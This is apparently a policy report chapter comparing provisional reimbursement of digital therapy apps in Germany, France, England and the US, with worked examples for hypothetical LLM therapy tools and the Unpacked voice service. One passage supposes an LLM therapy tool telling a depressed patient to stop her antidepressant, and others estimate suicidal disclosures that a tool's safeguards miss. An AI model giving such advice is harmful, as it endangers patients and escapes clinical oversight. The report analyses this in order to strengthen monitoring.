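Insurers and makers describe the same record differently. Of the 50 provisional apps whose trial period had ended, 34 (68 per cent) became permanent, but one in five of those kept only part of its original scope. Counting these partial approvals as failures lowers the success rate to about 54 per cent. A year earlier, GKV-Spitzenverband concluded from a similar count that only about half of the apps had achieved the effects their makers promised.

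Mental health apps succeeded in 18 of 21 completed trial periods, compared with 16 of 29 for apps treating other conditions. The mental health programmes may work well, since most use CBT methods with decades of research behind them. The test may also have been easier to pass, because patients' ratings of their own mood are more open to bias than a diabetic's laboratory values. The table doesn't show how much each explanation accounts for the difference.

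On 19 June 2021, BfArM provisionally listed two courses from the company Selfapy, one for generalised anxiety disorder and one for panic disorder. Selfapy charged 540 euros for each. BfArM made the anxiety listing permanent after 17 months but deleted the panic listing because Selfapy hadn't proved a benefit. The panic course may still have been useful, since a trial can also fail because too few people took part. Insurers paid about 490,000 euros for it in its first year, enough for roughly 900 prescriptions at the full price.

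The second year, which the law treats as an extension, has become normal. Trial periods have lasted 20 months on average. Of the 34 apps that succeeded, 17 needed two years or more, and only four, all for mental health conditions, needed a year or less.

Apps usually have too few users during this time for their makers to rule out rare harms, and reach large numbers only later. MindDoc, another mental health app that BfArM deleted, had about 850 prescriptions in its first year, and Selfapy's deleted course for chronic pain had about 330. Even if a maker followed 900 patients and found no case of a certain harm, it could exclude only risks above about 1 in 300. Patients activated deprexis, which has been permanently listed since February 2021, about 22,600 times in 2025. At that rate, it takes about seven weeks to reach the 3,000 users needed to exclude a risk of 1 in 1,000, provided that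 somebody follows them.

### Prices, repayments and insolvencies

Makers' own prices average 544 euros for 90 days, and the negotiated prices that replace them average 227 euros. (Brecher and colleagues give the negotiated average as 266 euros, probably by mistake, since the highest price in their own range is 248 euros.) The most expensive app so far was levidex, a programme for people with multiple sclerosis, at 2,077.40 euros. Its negotiated price is 247.81 euros, although this is for 90 days of use and the original price was for a one-off licence.

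The negotiated price applies from month 13, but insurers and the maker can't negotiate until the trial period is over. In month 18 of a trial, insurers are therefore still paying the maker's price. Once they agree a price, the maker has to pay back the difference for every month from month 13 on. If BfArM deletes the app, the price from month 13 is normally zero, so the maker has to pay back everything it has received since then.

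The maker keeps the first year's income whatever happens. This came to about 7.5 million euros for the 16 deleted apps. GKV-Spitzenverband calculates that insurers have paid 56 million euros more in apps' first years than they would have at negotiated prices, and have advanced another 63 million in later months. It describes the combined 119 million as business promotion by the insurers. That description is fair for the 56 million, but the 63 million is closer to an interest-free loan because makers have to repay it.

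Insurers lose such a loan if the maker goes bankrupt. By the end of 2025, nine makers had filed for insolvency, and insurers risked losing more than 25 million euros in claims over deleted apps. Few makers reduce this risk by lowering their price after the first year, although several did in 2025.

Litigation can increase insurers' losses. BfArM listed sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine, in October 2022 and removed it 24 months later for lack of proof. A social court then ordered BfArM to list it again while the maker's case continued. Insurers kept paying 690 euros per prescription, for a total of more than three years. Insolvency proceedings against the maker began in February 2025, and insurers may have lost more than 10 million euros. BfArM removed the app again in January 2026 after a higher court's decision.

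Courts have good reason to grant such orders, because a wrongful deletion could ruin a small company before it wins its case. With an LLM therapy tool, however, the delay could also affect safety. Patients would keep receiving the tool after BfArM had concluded that its benefit was unproven, and the main evidence of its safety might be the original CE assessment.

### Should Germany keep the trial period?

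The insurers' association, GKV-Spitzenverband, wants to abolish provisional listing. It argues that contributions should pay for proven benefit, not for companies' development, and that negotiated prices should apply from the first day. In its previous report, it proposed that the Federal Joint Committee, which decides what statutory insurance covers, should judge benefit instead of BfArM. For class IIb apps, it wanted a deeper assessment of benefits and risks together. This would close the gap between the notified body's safety review and BfArM's test of benefit, but only for those apps.

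The AOK group of insurers made similar demands in August 2026. According to the trade news report *AOK fordert Verbot von Rezeptservices* by APOTHEKE ADHOC, the group wants to end the trial rule and free pricing, and to hold apps to the same standard of proof as other insured treatments. It also proposes a compulsory test period for users and that patients pay part of the cost.

Makers reply that the trial period works. Meskendahl and Bachmann, writing for the makers' association, say the success of 34 out of 50 apps confirms that preliminary studies are a very robust indicator of later proof. This overstates how well these studies predict proof, since BfArM had also accepted them for the 16 deleted apps. The makers' better argument is that only 14 apps entered with proof, and ten of those came from two companies, GAIA and HelloBetter. Without provisional listing, the scheme would probably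 favour companies that already had trial results or wealthy investors.

Brecher and colleagues consider provisional listing logical, because patients get quick access and makers get time to produce evidence. But they point out that small companies struggle with applying twice, first for the provisional listing and then for the permanent one. They also stress that BfArM must remove apps that fail, since the directory would otherwise fill with products of no clear benefit.

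Germany could solve most of the financial problem without abolishing the trial period. If insurers paid 227 euros from the first day, makers would still have some income during their trials, and those whose trials succeeded would have to repay almost nothing. But some start-ups could no longer afford a trial, and makers of deleted apps would still owe money for the second year.

The German parliament has so far concentrated on prices. Volume discounts and payment linked to results take effect in 2027. *Digitalverband warnt vor neuen DiGA-Abschlägen* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, 2026) reports that an amendment to the emergency care bill would also cut an app's price, from January 2027, by the share of users who stop within 28 days. If 30 per cent stopped, a price of 227 euros would fall to 159. The app makers' association objects that some patients stop because they have reached their goal early,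 gone into hospital or developed a condition that rules out the app.

Under this proposal, the maker of an LLM therapy tool would earn more by keeping a lonely patient talking until day 29, even if the patient should see a doctor on day 10.

### France's PECAN scheme and early value assessment in England

France has had a similar scheme, PECAN (*prise en charge anticipée numérique*, or early coverage of digital devices), since March 2024. Brecher and colleagues say it borrows much of its design from the German one. It covers therapy apps and remote monitoring in device classes I to III. The maker of a class IIb tool for depression could therefore apply in France while the tool's trial was still running, but not in Germany.

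French deadlines are much tighter. The maker needs a CE mark, early data suggesting that the product is an innovation, and studies already under way. Coverage lasts one year and can't be renewed. The maker of a therapy app has to apply for permanent reimbursement within about six months, so the trial must be nearly finished when coverage begins. The government also sets a flat rate, so makers can't choose the first-year price.

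Only four products had used PECAN by the end of 2025, and Meskendahl and Bachmann report that all four were for remote monitoring. So France had not yet provisionally covered any therapy app, for mental health or anything else. The short deadline may be one reason, since 14 of the 18 mental health apps that moved from provisional to permanent listing in Germany took more than a year to do so.

England's early value assessment gives a product a recommendation but no guaranteed payment. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments, introduced it in 2022 for products that address an unmet need but have limited evidence. An expert committee can recommend using a product while the maker collects more evidence, restrict it to research or advise against it. NICE also publishes a plan listing the evidence gaps and reviews its advice,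 often after several years, depending on the topic. Regional health budget holders decide whether to pay, though Meskendahl and Bachmann mention plans for a nationally funded route from 2026.

Mental health products were among the first to go through this process. In 2023, NICE recommended several digital therapies for adults with depression, to be used with support from a trained practitioner while their makers collected more evidence. One was deprexis, which BfArM had listed permanently two years earlier with proof of benefit. German insurers were already paying for it as a proven treatment when NICE asked for more evidence on how it performed in the NHS.

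NICE also assessed virtual reality programmes for people with psychosis who are afraid to leave home. It recommended one, gameChange, for early use by people with severe avoidance, and restricted two competitors to research. The German procedure has no research-only category. If BfArM refuses a provisional listing, the maker can still run a trial, but it can also keep selling the app privately.

### An LLM therapy tool, month by month

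Suppose a company applies to BfArM with a CE-marked class IIa LLM therapy tool for mild to moderate depression. It plans a study that will recruit 300 people, 25 a month, and half of them will use the tool for twelve weeks. Outside the study, 200 patients a month activate the tool on prescription. The company charges the average price of 544 euros, although it could charge more because the price caps don't apply to AI-based apps.

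| Month | The study | Patients outside the study so far | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 0 | BfArM examines the pilot data and the evaluation plan | None on prescription | None |
| 3 | 75 people have joined, and the first are finishing | 600 | Maker's price |
| 12 | The last of the 300 joins; the maker needs an extension | 2,400 | 1.3 million euros, which the maker keeps |
| 15 | The last participant finishes | 3,000 | Maker's price, subject to repayment |
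| 17 | The maker submits its results | 3,400 | Maker's price, subject to repayment |
| 20 | BfArM decides | 4,000 | 870,000 euros received since month 13 |

If BfArM grants the permanent listing and the negotiated price is 227 euros, the maker owes insurers about 507,000 euros. If BfArM deletes the tool, the maker owes the full 870,000 euros. The maker may have spent that money long before then on running the tool and the study. To finish the study within the first year, with three months for treatment and two for analysis, the maker would have to recruit all 300 people by month 7, or about 43 a month.

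To support its case for the extension, the maker may want to show BfArM partial results that suggest later proof is likely. By month 10, the 175 people who joined in the first seven months will have finished. But each extra look at the results raises the risk of a false positive. If researchers test twice at the usual 5 per cent level, once halfway through and once at the end, the risk is about 8 per cent. The evaluation plan should therefore fix the timing and threshold of any early look. The study also depends on the tool staying the same, which it may not if the supplier retires the foundation model in month 9.

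By month 20, about 27 patients outside the study will have used the tool for every patient using it in the study. At the rates in the earlier example, about 80 of the 4,000 patients outside the study will have disclosed suicidal thoughts, and the tool will have missed eight of them. The study will include only about three such patients among those using the tool, so it could easily record no missed crises.

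If BfArM delists the tool in month 20, around 600 patients will be in the middle of their 90 days, and none of them will be able to get a follow-up prescription. Losing a conversation partner they have confided in for weeks could be much harder than losing a set of exercises, so the maker should plan how to transfer these patients to other care.

### What paying patients are told, and who can stop the tool

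The 150 study participants would get better protection than the 4,000 paying patients, even though both groups use the same unproven tool. An ethics committee normally reviews a study before it starts. Researchers check that each person is suitable and explain what might go wrong, what the alternatives are and that nobody yet knows whether the tool helps. Participants then consent and can leave at any time.

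A patient outside the study agrees mainly to the processing of personal data. The DiGA ordinance requires this consent, which can cover use of the data to prove the app's benefit. The ordinance doesn't require the maker to obtain consent to an unproven treatment. The directory marks the listing as provisional, and a conscientious doctor will explain what that means, but patients may never look at the directory. GKV-Spitzenverband reports that some makers advertise provisional apps as clinically proven while BfArM's assessment is pending.

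Screening may also be less thorough. Some makers work with telemedicine platforms, where a patient fills in a short questionnaire and then has a video call with an unfamiliar doctor, who certifies the diagnosis needed for the app. Prescriptions don't state the diagnosis, and insurers may not collect it. According to the association, insurers' analyses found that a relevant share of users didn't have the condition the app was for, had a condition that ruled it out or still lacked a confirmed diagnosis. A patient with psychosis whom researchers would have excluded from the study could get an LLM therapy tool this way.

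A well-run trial has stopping rules. For example, an independent committee might compare the two groups after 150 people had finished, and halt the study if clearly more of those using the tool had become severely worse. For the paying patients, there is no comparison group and no agreed threshold. The maker has to report serious incidents, and the authorities can restrict a dangerous device, but only after someone notices the harm and connects it with the tool. The duty to report data on use and health begins only with a permanent listing, so the scheme requires less routine data from paying patients during the provisional listing, even though less is known about the tool then.

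Defenders of the scheme can point out that the tool has a CE mark and that doctors prescribe other treatments on modest evidence. For many patients, the alternative is a 20-week wait or a general chatbot that nobody has examined for this purpose. Full trial procedures for every paying patient would be expensive and would probably lead some of them to use a general chatbot instead.

Some safeguards would cost much less. The tool's first screen could say that its benefit is unproven and when BfArM expects to decide. BfArM could also limit paid use at first to 1,500 patients who agree to let trained staff read their conversations. About 30 of them would disclose suicidal thoughts. If the tool missed none of those 30, that would be just enough to show that it misses fewer than one in ten. At 200 patients a month, the maker would have the result in month 8, a year before BfArM's decision. Reading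 the conversations would take many staff hours, which the first year's income could help to pay for.

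## Provisional use under Medicare in the United States

In July 2026 the United States began paying for some digital devices before their makers had proved a benefit. Within weeks it had admitted an LLM therapy tool, which Germany apparently hasn't done. Two federal programmes make this possible. Under TEMPO, the FDA lets selected makers supply devices it has not authorised. ACCESS is part of Medicare, the federal insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. It pays for care that uses those devices, and pays less if too few patients improve.

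### How TEMPO and ACCESS fit together

A maker normally needs the FDA's authorisation before it can claim that its software improves depression. To test an unauthorised device on patients, it may also need a special exemption, the patients' informed consent and approval from an ethics board. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* explains that a maker can ask the agency to state that it does not intend to enforce such requirements in a defined setting. This enforcement discretion does not change the law or authorise the device.

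That setting is ACCESS, a ten-year experiment that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began on 5 July 2026. Under CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*, clinics and other organisations enrolled in Medicare receive a fixed yearly amount for managing a patient's chronic condition, however many calls or sessions that takes. The maker of a device can join ACCESS itself or supply an organisation that has joined. The FDA's promise doesn't cover offering the same device for the same purpose to privately insured patients.

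TEMPO provides no money, so payment comes through ACCESS. ACCESS requires its participants to follow FDA rules, which would exclude unauthorised devices if not for TEMPO. While a patient uses the device, the organisation sends CMS the symptom scores that determine the payment. The maker separately sends data on the device's performance to the FDA, for use in a later application for authorisation.

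ACCESS participants must still comply with state law. On its face, the Illinois ban on therapeutic communication by AI would therefore keep an AI therapist out of that state, even though Medicare is a national programme.

### Getting into the pilot, and leaving it

The FDA plans to select up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas. Two areas cover heart, kidney and metabolic disease at different stages, one covers chronic musculoskeletal pain, and the fourth, behavioural health, covers depression and anxiety. By 21 August 2026 the agency had selected four makers, two of them in behavioural health, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. No other mental health maker appears to have joined by early December.

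To be eligible, a product must meet the legal definition of a device, be intended to improve outcomes in one of the four areas, and be used alongside outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician. The maker must also be based in the United States. The FDA accepts a company as US-based if it was formed in a US state, has a federal tax number, and keeps its quality records at a registered American site. Limbic, which has its headquarters in London, can therefore presumably take part through an American company.

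The device must also not present a potential for serious risk to patients. This is a surprising condition for an AI therapist to meet, because in Germany a tool that treated depression without a clinician deciding on the therapy would probably be in too high a risk class for a provisional listing. The FDA presumably took clinicians' supervision and the exclusion of high-risk patients into account. If so, its judgement is sound only while those safeguards work.

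From applicants that interest it, the FDA requests:

- a description of the device and the claims the maker wants to make;
- data showing that it is adequately safe and works as designed, and supporting a reasonable expectation of benefit;
- information about the maker's quality management;
- a plan for reducing risks and for collecting real-world data;
- performance goals and a plan for the statistical analysis;
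- a timeline for collecting the data and applying for authorisation;
- a plan for interim reports, perhaps every six months, on adverse events, new risks and progress.

Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare that the company submitted more than 100 pages, including nine peer-reviewed studies (*Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*). The FDA expects makers to have a compliant quality system during the pilot but doesn't intend to request detailed documents about it when it selects participants.

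A reasonable expectation of benefit is much less than proof. The FDA's public list, *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), states that the devices' effectiveness for their pilot uses has "not yet been evaluated by the FDA". A company that advertised its place in the pilot as FDA approval would therefore mislead patients.

The FDA has set no maximum length of participation. It expects each maker to discuss a timeline for authorisation and eventually apply. In their presentation *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, agency officials Jacobs and Bernstein add that makers can hold "sprint" discussions to settle a particular question within a set period, such as 45 days. They also warn that the pilot data may not be enough for authorisation and that a place in TEMPO doesn't predict the agency's decision.

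If the FDA refused authorisation, it would presumably withdraw its promise, and the maker would have to stop supplying the device, though the patients using it would still need care. An organisation that leaves ACCESS voluntarily must give 180 days' notice, keep treating its patients during that time and refer them to other providers. If Limbic lost permission to use Unpacked, its clinicians might have to take over a caseload that the company had planned around software.

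### What Medicare pays for in behavioural health

Medicare measures depression with the PHQ-9 and anxiety with the GAD-7, a similar seven-item questionnaire. Every patient completes both questionnaires at the start and end of a twelve-month care period, and the organisation also reports the relevant scores each quarter. To count as a success, a patient must have few symptoms left at the end or have improved by a minimum amount.

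Patients also complete the WHODAS 2.0, a twelve-question World Health Organization survey about how well they manage daily life, and rate their overall change at the end. These measures partly cover the broader outcomes that the FDA's advisers wanted. But for now the organisation only has to submit the WHODAS score, and CMS may start judging the score itself in the second year at the earliest.

The payment is $180 for the first year and $90 for a follow-on year, according to CMS. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *CMS ACCESS Model Update* explains that Medicare pays 80 per cent of this and the patient 20 per cent. Medicare withholds half of its share until the year is over. Limbic doesn't charge patients their $36 share, so it can earn at most $144 per patient in the first year. It receives $72 of that in instalments, and the other $72 depends on results.

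In the first year, Medicare pays an organisation the full amount if at least half of its patients meet their targets. If fewer do, it pays a fraction of that amount equal to the success rate divided by 50 per cent, but never less than half of the full amount.

| Patients who meet their targets | Medicare's payment per patient for a full year |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent or more | $144 |
| 40 per cent | $115 |
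| 30 per cent | $86 |
| 25 per cent or fewer | $72 |

CMS calculates the success rate from completed care periods. Suppose 1,000 people start, 300 leave early because the calls don't help them, and 350 of the remaining 700 meet their targets. The organisation then has a success rate of 50 per cent and earns the full amount for those 700, though only 35 per cent of the people who started are known to have improved. It loses the monthly payments for those who left, so it has some reason to keep them. Patients can switch or leave the programme from 90 days after enrolling.

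Some patients will also meet their targets without effective treatment, just as people on the waiting list in the Therabot trial improved. Paying for improvement therefore partly rewards natural recovery, but it still gives companies more reason to care about results than the German flat rate does.

A second deduction could discourage referrals. CMS reduces payment if more than 10 per cent of an organisation's patients begin certain substitute services elsewhere for the same condition, and its list for behavioural health includes individual psychotherapy. If 20 per cent of Unpacked's patients started seeing another provider's therapist, Medicare would pay 80/90 of the full amount, or $128 instead of $144. The rule is meant to keep Medicare from paying twice. But a patient who isn't getting better on the telephone may need that therapist, and ACCESS also obliges organisations to refer patients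 whose needs exceed what they offer. CMS applies only the larger of the two deductions, so a company already losing 20 per cent for poor results would lose nothing more by making these referrals.

### Could ACCESS show whether Unpacked works?

ACCESS has a randomised control group, which paid use in Germany lacks. When an organisation checks whether a patient is eligible, CMS randomly assigns one in ten patients to the control group. Those patients keep all ordinary Medicare benefits but can't join ACCESS for the next twelve months.

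This could produce strong evidence at little extra cost. If 2,500 eligible people applied for Unpacked, about 2,250 would receive it and 250 would not. Even with groups this unequal, a comparison would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small effect size of about 0.2. None of the trials of LLM therapy tools described so far could reliably detect an effect that small.

However, CMS designed the evaluation to find out whether ACCESS as a whole saves money and maintains or improves quality, and it plans to use insurance claims and surveys. To judge Unpacked, CMS would also have to collect PHQ-9 scores from the people turned away and analyse Limbic's applicants separately. The FDA could ask for this analysis as part of Limbic's plan for real-world data, since it already wants the two programmes to share outcome measures. CMS may reduce or end the randomisation in later years.

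No results from the mental health participants appear to be public yet. The first care periods began in July 2026, so full-year outcomes can't be available before July 2027. If Limbic reports to the FDA every six months, its first report would be due around February 2027.

### Unpacked

Unpacked is a service in which an AI voice agent conducts CBT by telephone in scheduled 20-minute sessions. Medicare patients with clinically significant depression or anxiety can use it from a landline, without an app or an internet connection. This matters for older people, who are under-represented among therapy patients. Fierce Healthcare also reports a Limbic study in which patients formed a stronger therapeutic alliance (the working relationship with the therapist) by voice than by text. A stronger alliance may help the treatment, but it could also make it harder for a lonely patient to stop.

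Limbic uses the foundation model with the risk screen and the final check on drafts that Innolitics described. The company can replace the model, which makes it less dependent on one supplier, but if it does, its pilot data may come from more than one model.

Several layers are safer than one only if they fail on different occasions. Suppose the risk screen and the final check each miss one warning in ten. If their errors were unrelated, only one warning in a hundred would get past both. But both could easily miss an elderly man's mumbled remark that his daughter "won't have to bother much longer". If the screen classifies this as a remark about her visits, the model may draft a kind reply about family, and the final check may not flag it. If the two checks tend to miss the same warnings in this way, the combined miss rate could be close to one in ten.

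The other safeguard is the clinicians in the medical group Limbic set up, who are responsible for every patient. They respond to safety alerts and review patients' progress and the content of sessions. In an announcement carried by City AM, Limbic promises that licensed clinicians will supervise patients' care from beginning to end.

How closely clinicians can supervise depends partly on money. If a patient has twelve sessions, each transcript takes twelve minutes to read and a clinician costs $60 an hour, reading every transcript would cost $144, which is all that Medicare pays Limbic for the year. Clinicians will probably have to rely on summaries and software flags, so they may not see warning signs that the software misses. Staff in the Therabot trial, by contrast, monitored every message. Harper told Fierce Healthcare that the ACCESS rate is more or less based on the assumption that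 companies will use new technology to lower costs. Becker's Behavioral Health's *‘The economics just don’t work’* reports criticism of the rates, which for behavioural health are less than half those for established heart, kidney and metabolic disease.

ACCESS excludes many of the patients for whom an AI therapist would be most dangerous. The behavioural health track doesn't admit people with:

- suicidal or homicidal thoughts;
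- schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or psychotic depression;
- moderate to severe dementia;
- a severe, active eating disorder.

It also excludes pregnant women, people in hospice or palliative care and frail people over 80. MedTech Dive reports that Unpacked has its own contraindications and is available only in English. These rules lower the risk considerably, but they work mainly at enrolment. A patient who has no suicidal thoughts at enrolment may develop them later, for example after a bereavement, and the software or a clinician then has to detect them.

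Limbic says its other products have supported 850,000 patients in Britain and a dozen American states, and Britain certified one of them as a class IIa device. In the United States, however, its tools have mostly handled intake, triage, scheduling and support during treatment. That record provides little evidence about how safely a voice agent conducts the treatment itself.

### SonderMind's app

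SonderMind, a company in Denver, takes a more cautious approach. Its Adjunctive Care Application is a smartphone app to help reduce depression and anxiety. According to Becker's, it is for people aged 22 and over with moderate symptoms, who use it alongside therapy or medication. MedTech Dive lists suicidality, manic episodes, psychosis and post-traumatic stress disorder as reasons not to use it.

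SonderMind's app may not be an LLM therapy tool. Of the first four participants, Becker's names only Limbic and Cadence, which makes software for managing blood pressure medication, as using generative AI. SonderMind's intended use resembles that of products the FDA has already authorised, such as Rejoyn, which people with depression use while taking an antidepressant. If such an app fails to help, the patient still has the other treatment, whereas many of Unpacked's patients may have no other therapy.

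The difference will also limit what the pilot can show. A patient who starts SonderMind's app and a new antidepressant in the same month may improve because of either, and the average change in PHQ-9 scores won't separate the two effects.

### Who sets the safety limits?

Critics of TEMPO can object that makers help set the standards by which the FDA will judge them. A maker proposes its own performance goals, risk plan, statistical analysis and reporting schedule. If it proposes that its tool should detect 90 per cent of suicidal disclosures, the FDA can insist on 95, but it has published no minimum. The FDA's public list gives only the intended use and contraindications, so a doctor who refers a patient can't find out which figure they agreed on. MedTech Dive reports that patient groups have asked for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health, though not of TEMPO in particular.

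Informed consent is another weak point. Makers can ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on consent and ethics boards, and the agency decides case by case. ACCESS has its own consent requirement, but it concerns the payment programme. Patients must be told that joining is voluntary, that only one organisation can treat them in each clinical area, when they can leave and what they will pay. The rules don't require anyone to tell them that the FDA has yet to evaluate whether the AI therapist works. As in Germany, a sentence telling them so at the start of the first session would fix this.

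ACCESS also has few rules on emergencies. The organisation's medical director, who must be a physician, has to help develop and approve a written safety plan with procedures for escalating care. When a patient needs more than the organisation can offer, it must make a good-faith referral and inform the patient's other doctors within ten days. Ten days is too long when a patient is suicidal, so the emergency response depends on the organisation's own plan.

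Defenders can point out that a clinician is responsible for each patient, the riskiest patients can't enrol, and the FDA accepts only a small number of makers. CMS can also remove an organisation for poor performance. Several of the FDA's advisers recommended the same sequence in 2025, with supervised use first and independent use later, if ever.

They can also argue that the data would not otherwise exist. Few trials of therapy chatbots have enrolled many people over 65, and without TEMPO, Limbic would have had to seek authorisation first or run a conventional study. Harper argues that the existing rules predate generative AI and that the FDA needs companies to work with. Meanwhile, the same patients can use general chatbots without clinician involvement, exclusions or reporting.

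The defence is convincing on supervision, provided that clinicians have time to supervise, but weaker on data. Adverse event reports will mainly include harms that somebody noticed, and symptom scores without a comparison group can't separate Unpacked's effect from natural recovery. The pilot's risks would be much easier to justify if the FDA required clinicians to read a random sample of unflagged sessions and published the number of missed warnings they found. Reading one session in twenty would cost about $7 per patient per year on the figures above.

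### The German and American schemes compared

| | Provisional DiGA listing | TEMPO with ACCESS |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before entry | CE mark, pilot data that make a benefit plausible, and an evaluation plan by an independent institution | Data on safety and a reasonable expectation of benefit; the maker proposes the evaluation plan |
| Who checks safety | A notified body, before the CE mark; BfArM normally accepts the result | The FDA, at selection and through interim reports, without a full premarket review |
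| Duration | Twelve months, with an extension of up to twelve more | No fixed limit; the FDA discusses a timeline with each maker |
| Human supervision | None required after the prescription | A clinician supervises treatment, and a physician oversees the organisation |
| Public reporting | The directory marks the listing as provisional; the maker must publish its study | The FDA lists devices and contraindications; CMS publishes each organisation's outcomes |

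Germany is stricter about evidence because makers must prove a benefit by a set date, though courts and extensions have sometimes moved that date. An American maker could in principle stay in the pilot for years while it discusses its timeline with the FDA.

The American scheme has stricter supervision requirements, which protect patients from the first day. The German scheme would let a patient use a provisionally listed LLM therapy tool for 90 days without a clinician seeing any of the therapy. Unpacked might still have difficulty entering the German scheme, because its device class would depend on how much of the treatment its clinicians decide.

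American public reporting may also be more useful. CMS will publish outcomes for each organisation, adjusted for how ill its patients were at the start. CMS's participant directory was online by 16 September 2026, when Andor Health's *Psynergy Health Listed in the CMS ACCESS Participant Directory on Medicare.gov* (2026) announced that one of the company's services was in it. But the published results will describe organisations, which may use several devices, and CMS will withhold figures based on too few patients. The results also won't include missed crises. The FDA has not promised to publish makers' interim reports, which should contain the adverse events.

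German insurers pay an average of 544 euros for 90 days of a newly listed app, while Medicare pays at most $144 for a year of Unpacked, including the cost of clinicians. People who pay into German health insurance risk overpaying for an app that doesn't work. In the United States, the greater danger is that a company will save money by cutting back on the supervision that justified its admission.

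### Billing codes for authorised devices

Medicare also has an ordinary way to pay for digital mental health treatment. Since January 2025, clinicians have been able to bill for supplying a device and introducing the patient to it (code G0552), and for the time they spend each month reviewing the patient's data and discussing the treatment (G0553 and G0554). These codes apply only to FDA-authorised devices, so Unpacked doesn't qualify.

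The FDA authorised Rejoyn for sale through its ordinary route, stating in the clearance letter that the app was substantially equivalent to devices already on the market. The maker of a generative tool would find it harder to show equivalence, because the existing devices follow scripts. The first such tool will probably need the FDA's separate procedure for new types of device. Makers of later products could then use that tool as a reference.

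Authorisation would let Limbic offer Unpacked to patients outside ACCESS, including the privately insured, and clinicians could bill Medicare for it through the ordinary codes. An organisation paid through ACCESS can't also bill for separate services for the same patient during the care period. The advantages of authorisation give makers a reason to finish their studies even without a deadline, but a company with disappointing results might prefer to stay in the pilot for as long as the FDA allows.

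### Medicare's roadmap for clinical AI

CMS wants to extend this kind of payment. In November 2026 it published an eight-page roadmap for clinical AI. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes it as the administration's most concrete step yet towards insurance coverage for AI as a form of care. The roadmap proposes paying by outcome for AI that manages chronic disease, screens patients or coaches them on lifestyle. It lists ACCESS as one way to do this, and the administration wants to expand the programme to primary care. CMS also hopes to work with the states to test similar payments in Medicaid, the insurance for people on low incomes.

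Under the roadmap, AI would begin with lower-risk uses and gain autonomy as evidence accumulated. The roadmap also favours national standards over differing state rules, which could eventually affect bans like the one in Illinois. So far it only states a direction. CMS is still working out how to value software in its payment rates, and Bettelheim notes that nobody has settled who is liable for an AI's mistakes.

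Vaidya (2026), in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*, reports that the conditions added to ACCESS will include substance use disorder and tobacco cessation, both of which therapy software already treats. TEMPO still covers only the original four areas. If the FDA extended it to addiction, makers could bring in LLM therapy tools for patients who relapse often and whose risk of overdose can change within a day. Periodic review would be much less adequate supervision for these patients.

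The roadmap's test for safety and effectiveness is whether AI is "better than today". CMS argues that the risks of AI should be weighed against "the delayed access, inconsistent quality, and avoidable errors of the status quo". This is sensible in principle, because patients on long waiting lists are also at risk. But the care available today varies between patients. A widower in a rural county may have no therapist within an hour's drive, so even a modestly helpful telephone service could improve his care. The same service could be worse for a woman who would otherwise start seeing a psychologist next month. The service could meet the roadmap's standard on average while leaving her worse off, so CMS would need to compare results separately for patients who could have had a human therapist.

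## Evidence collected after listing

The fourth premise is that monitoring after listing detects harm, including harm to people who stop using the tool. Regulators could use measurements of whether patients still benefit, reports of serious incidents, and reviews of what the tool said.

Suppose a woman with depression uses a listed LLM therapy tool for 90 days. In week six the tool tells her she sounds well enough to stop her antidepressant, and she does. In the last week she reports feeling much better. Two months later she is in hospital with a relapse. She counts as a success in the benefit data, and her relapse becomes an incident report only if somebody connects it with the tool. Someone who read the conversation in week six would have seen the mistake before she relapsed, and would have seen it even if she had ignored the advice. The DiGA rules require the benefit data and device law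 requires the incident reports, but neither specifically requires anyone to read conversations.

### What makers report under AbEM

The benefit data come from AbEM (*anwendungsbegleitende Erfolgsmessung*), roughly "measuring success during use". A 2024 law created AbEM, and the Bundesministerium für Gesundheit set out the details in an ordinance it adopted in January 2026. Makers of permanently listed apps compile the data for each quarter and send them to BfArM twice a year.

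| Data | Collected from | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes and sessions per week, dropout | All users | 15 April 2027 |
| Five statements on satisfaction | Volunteers, halfway through | 15 April 2028 |
| One question on health | Volunteers, in the last week | 15 April 2028 |
| A validated questionnaire for the condition | Volunteers, at the start and the end | 15 April 2029 |

In the satisfaction survey, patients rate from 0 to 10 how easy the app was to understand, how reliably it worked, whether they got help when they had questions, and whether it improved their understanding of their illness. They use the same scale to rate how likely they are to recommend it. For the health question, patients compare their health with how it was before the treatment, choosing one of seven answers from "very much worse" to "very much better". Makers that proved only an improvement in how care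 is organised don't report on health.

A patient with a 90-day app counts as a dropout after three weeks without using it, even if they later return. Makers report how many people stopped and in which week, but not why. Their reports therefore don't distinguish a patient who got bored from one who spent a month on a psychiatric ward after a suicide attempt.

The October 2025 draft from the Bundesministerium für Gesundheit had the same questions and deadlines as the adopted text, but would have required only the average weekly minutes of use and the standard error. The adopted text adds the median, quartiles, minimum and maximum. The maximum matters for detecting dependence, because a patient who talks to the tool for 30 hours a week can be hidden by an average of 50 minutes. The adopted text is weaker on follow-up, since it lets BfArM request further information if the figures are inconsistent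 or raise questions, whereas the draft allowed it to carry out additional checks for good reason.

Makers report less detail on the health question than on the satisfaction survey. For four of the five satisfaction statements, they must report how many users chose each answer. For health, they report only the average, spread, minimum, maximum, median and quartiles. BfArM will therefore know how many people gave an app three out of ten for reliability, but not how many said their health had become very much worse. Suppose 1,000 people answer and 20 of them choose "very much worse" when they would otherwise have chosen "somewhat better". The average falls by 0.08 points on the seven-point scale, and the median and quartiles probably stay the same. The minimum is the same whether one person or 20 gave that answer.

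BfArM publishes the main results once a maker has reported frequency of use for at least 200 people in a single quarter. GKV-Spitzenverband counted about 165,400 activations of 34 mental health apps in 2025, an average of roughly 1,200 per app per quarter. An app of average size will easily pass the threshold, but a new tool with few patients could go without published results for some time.

### Who answers the questions

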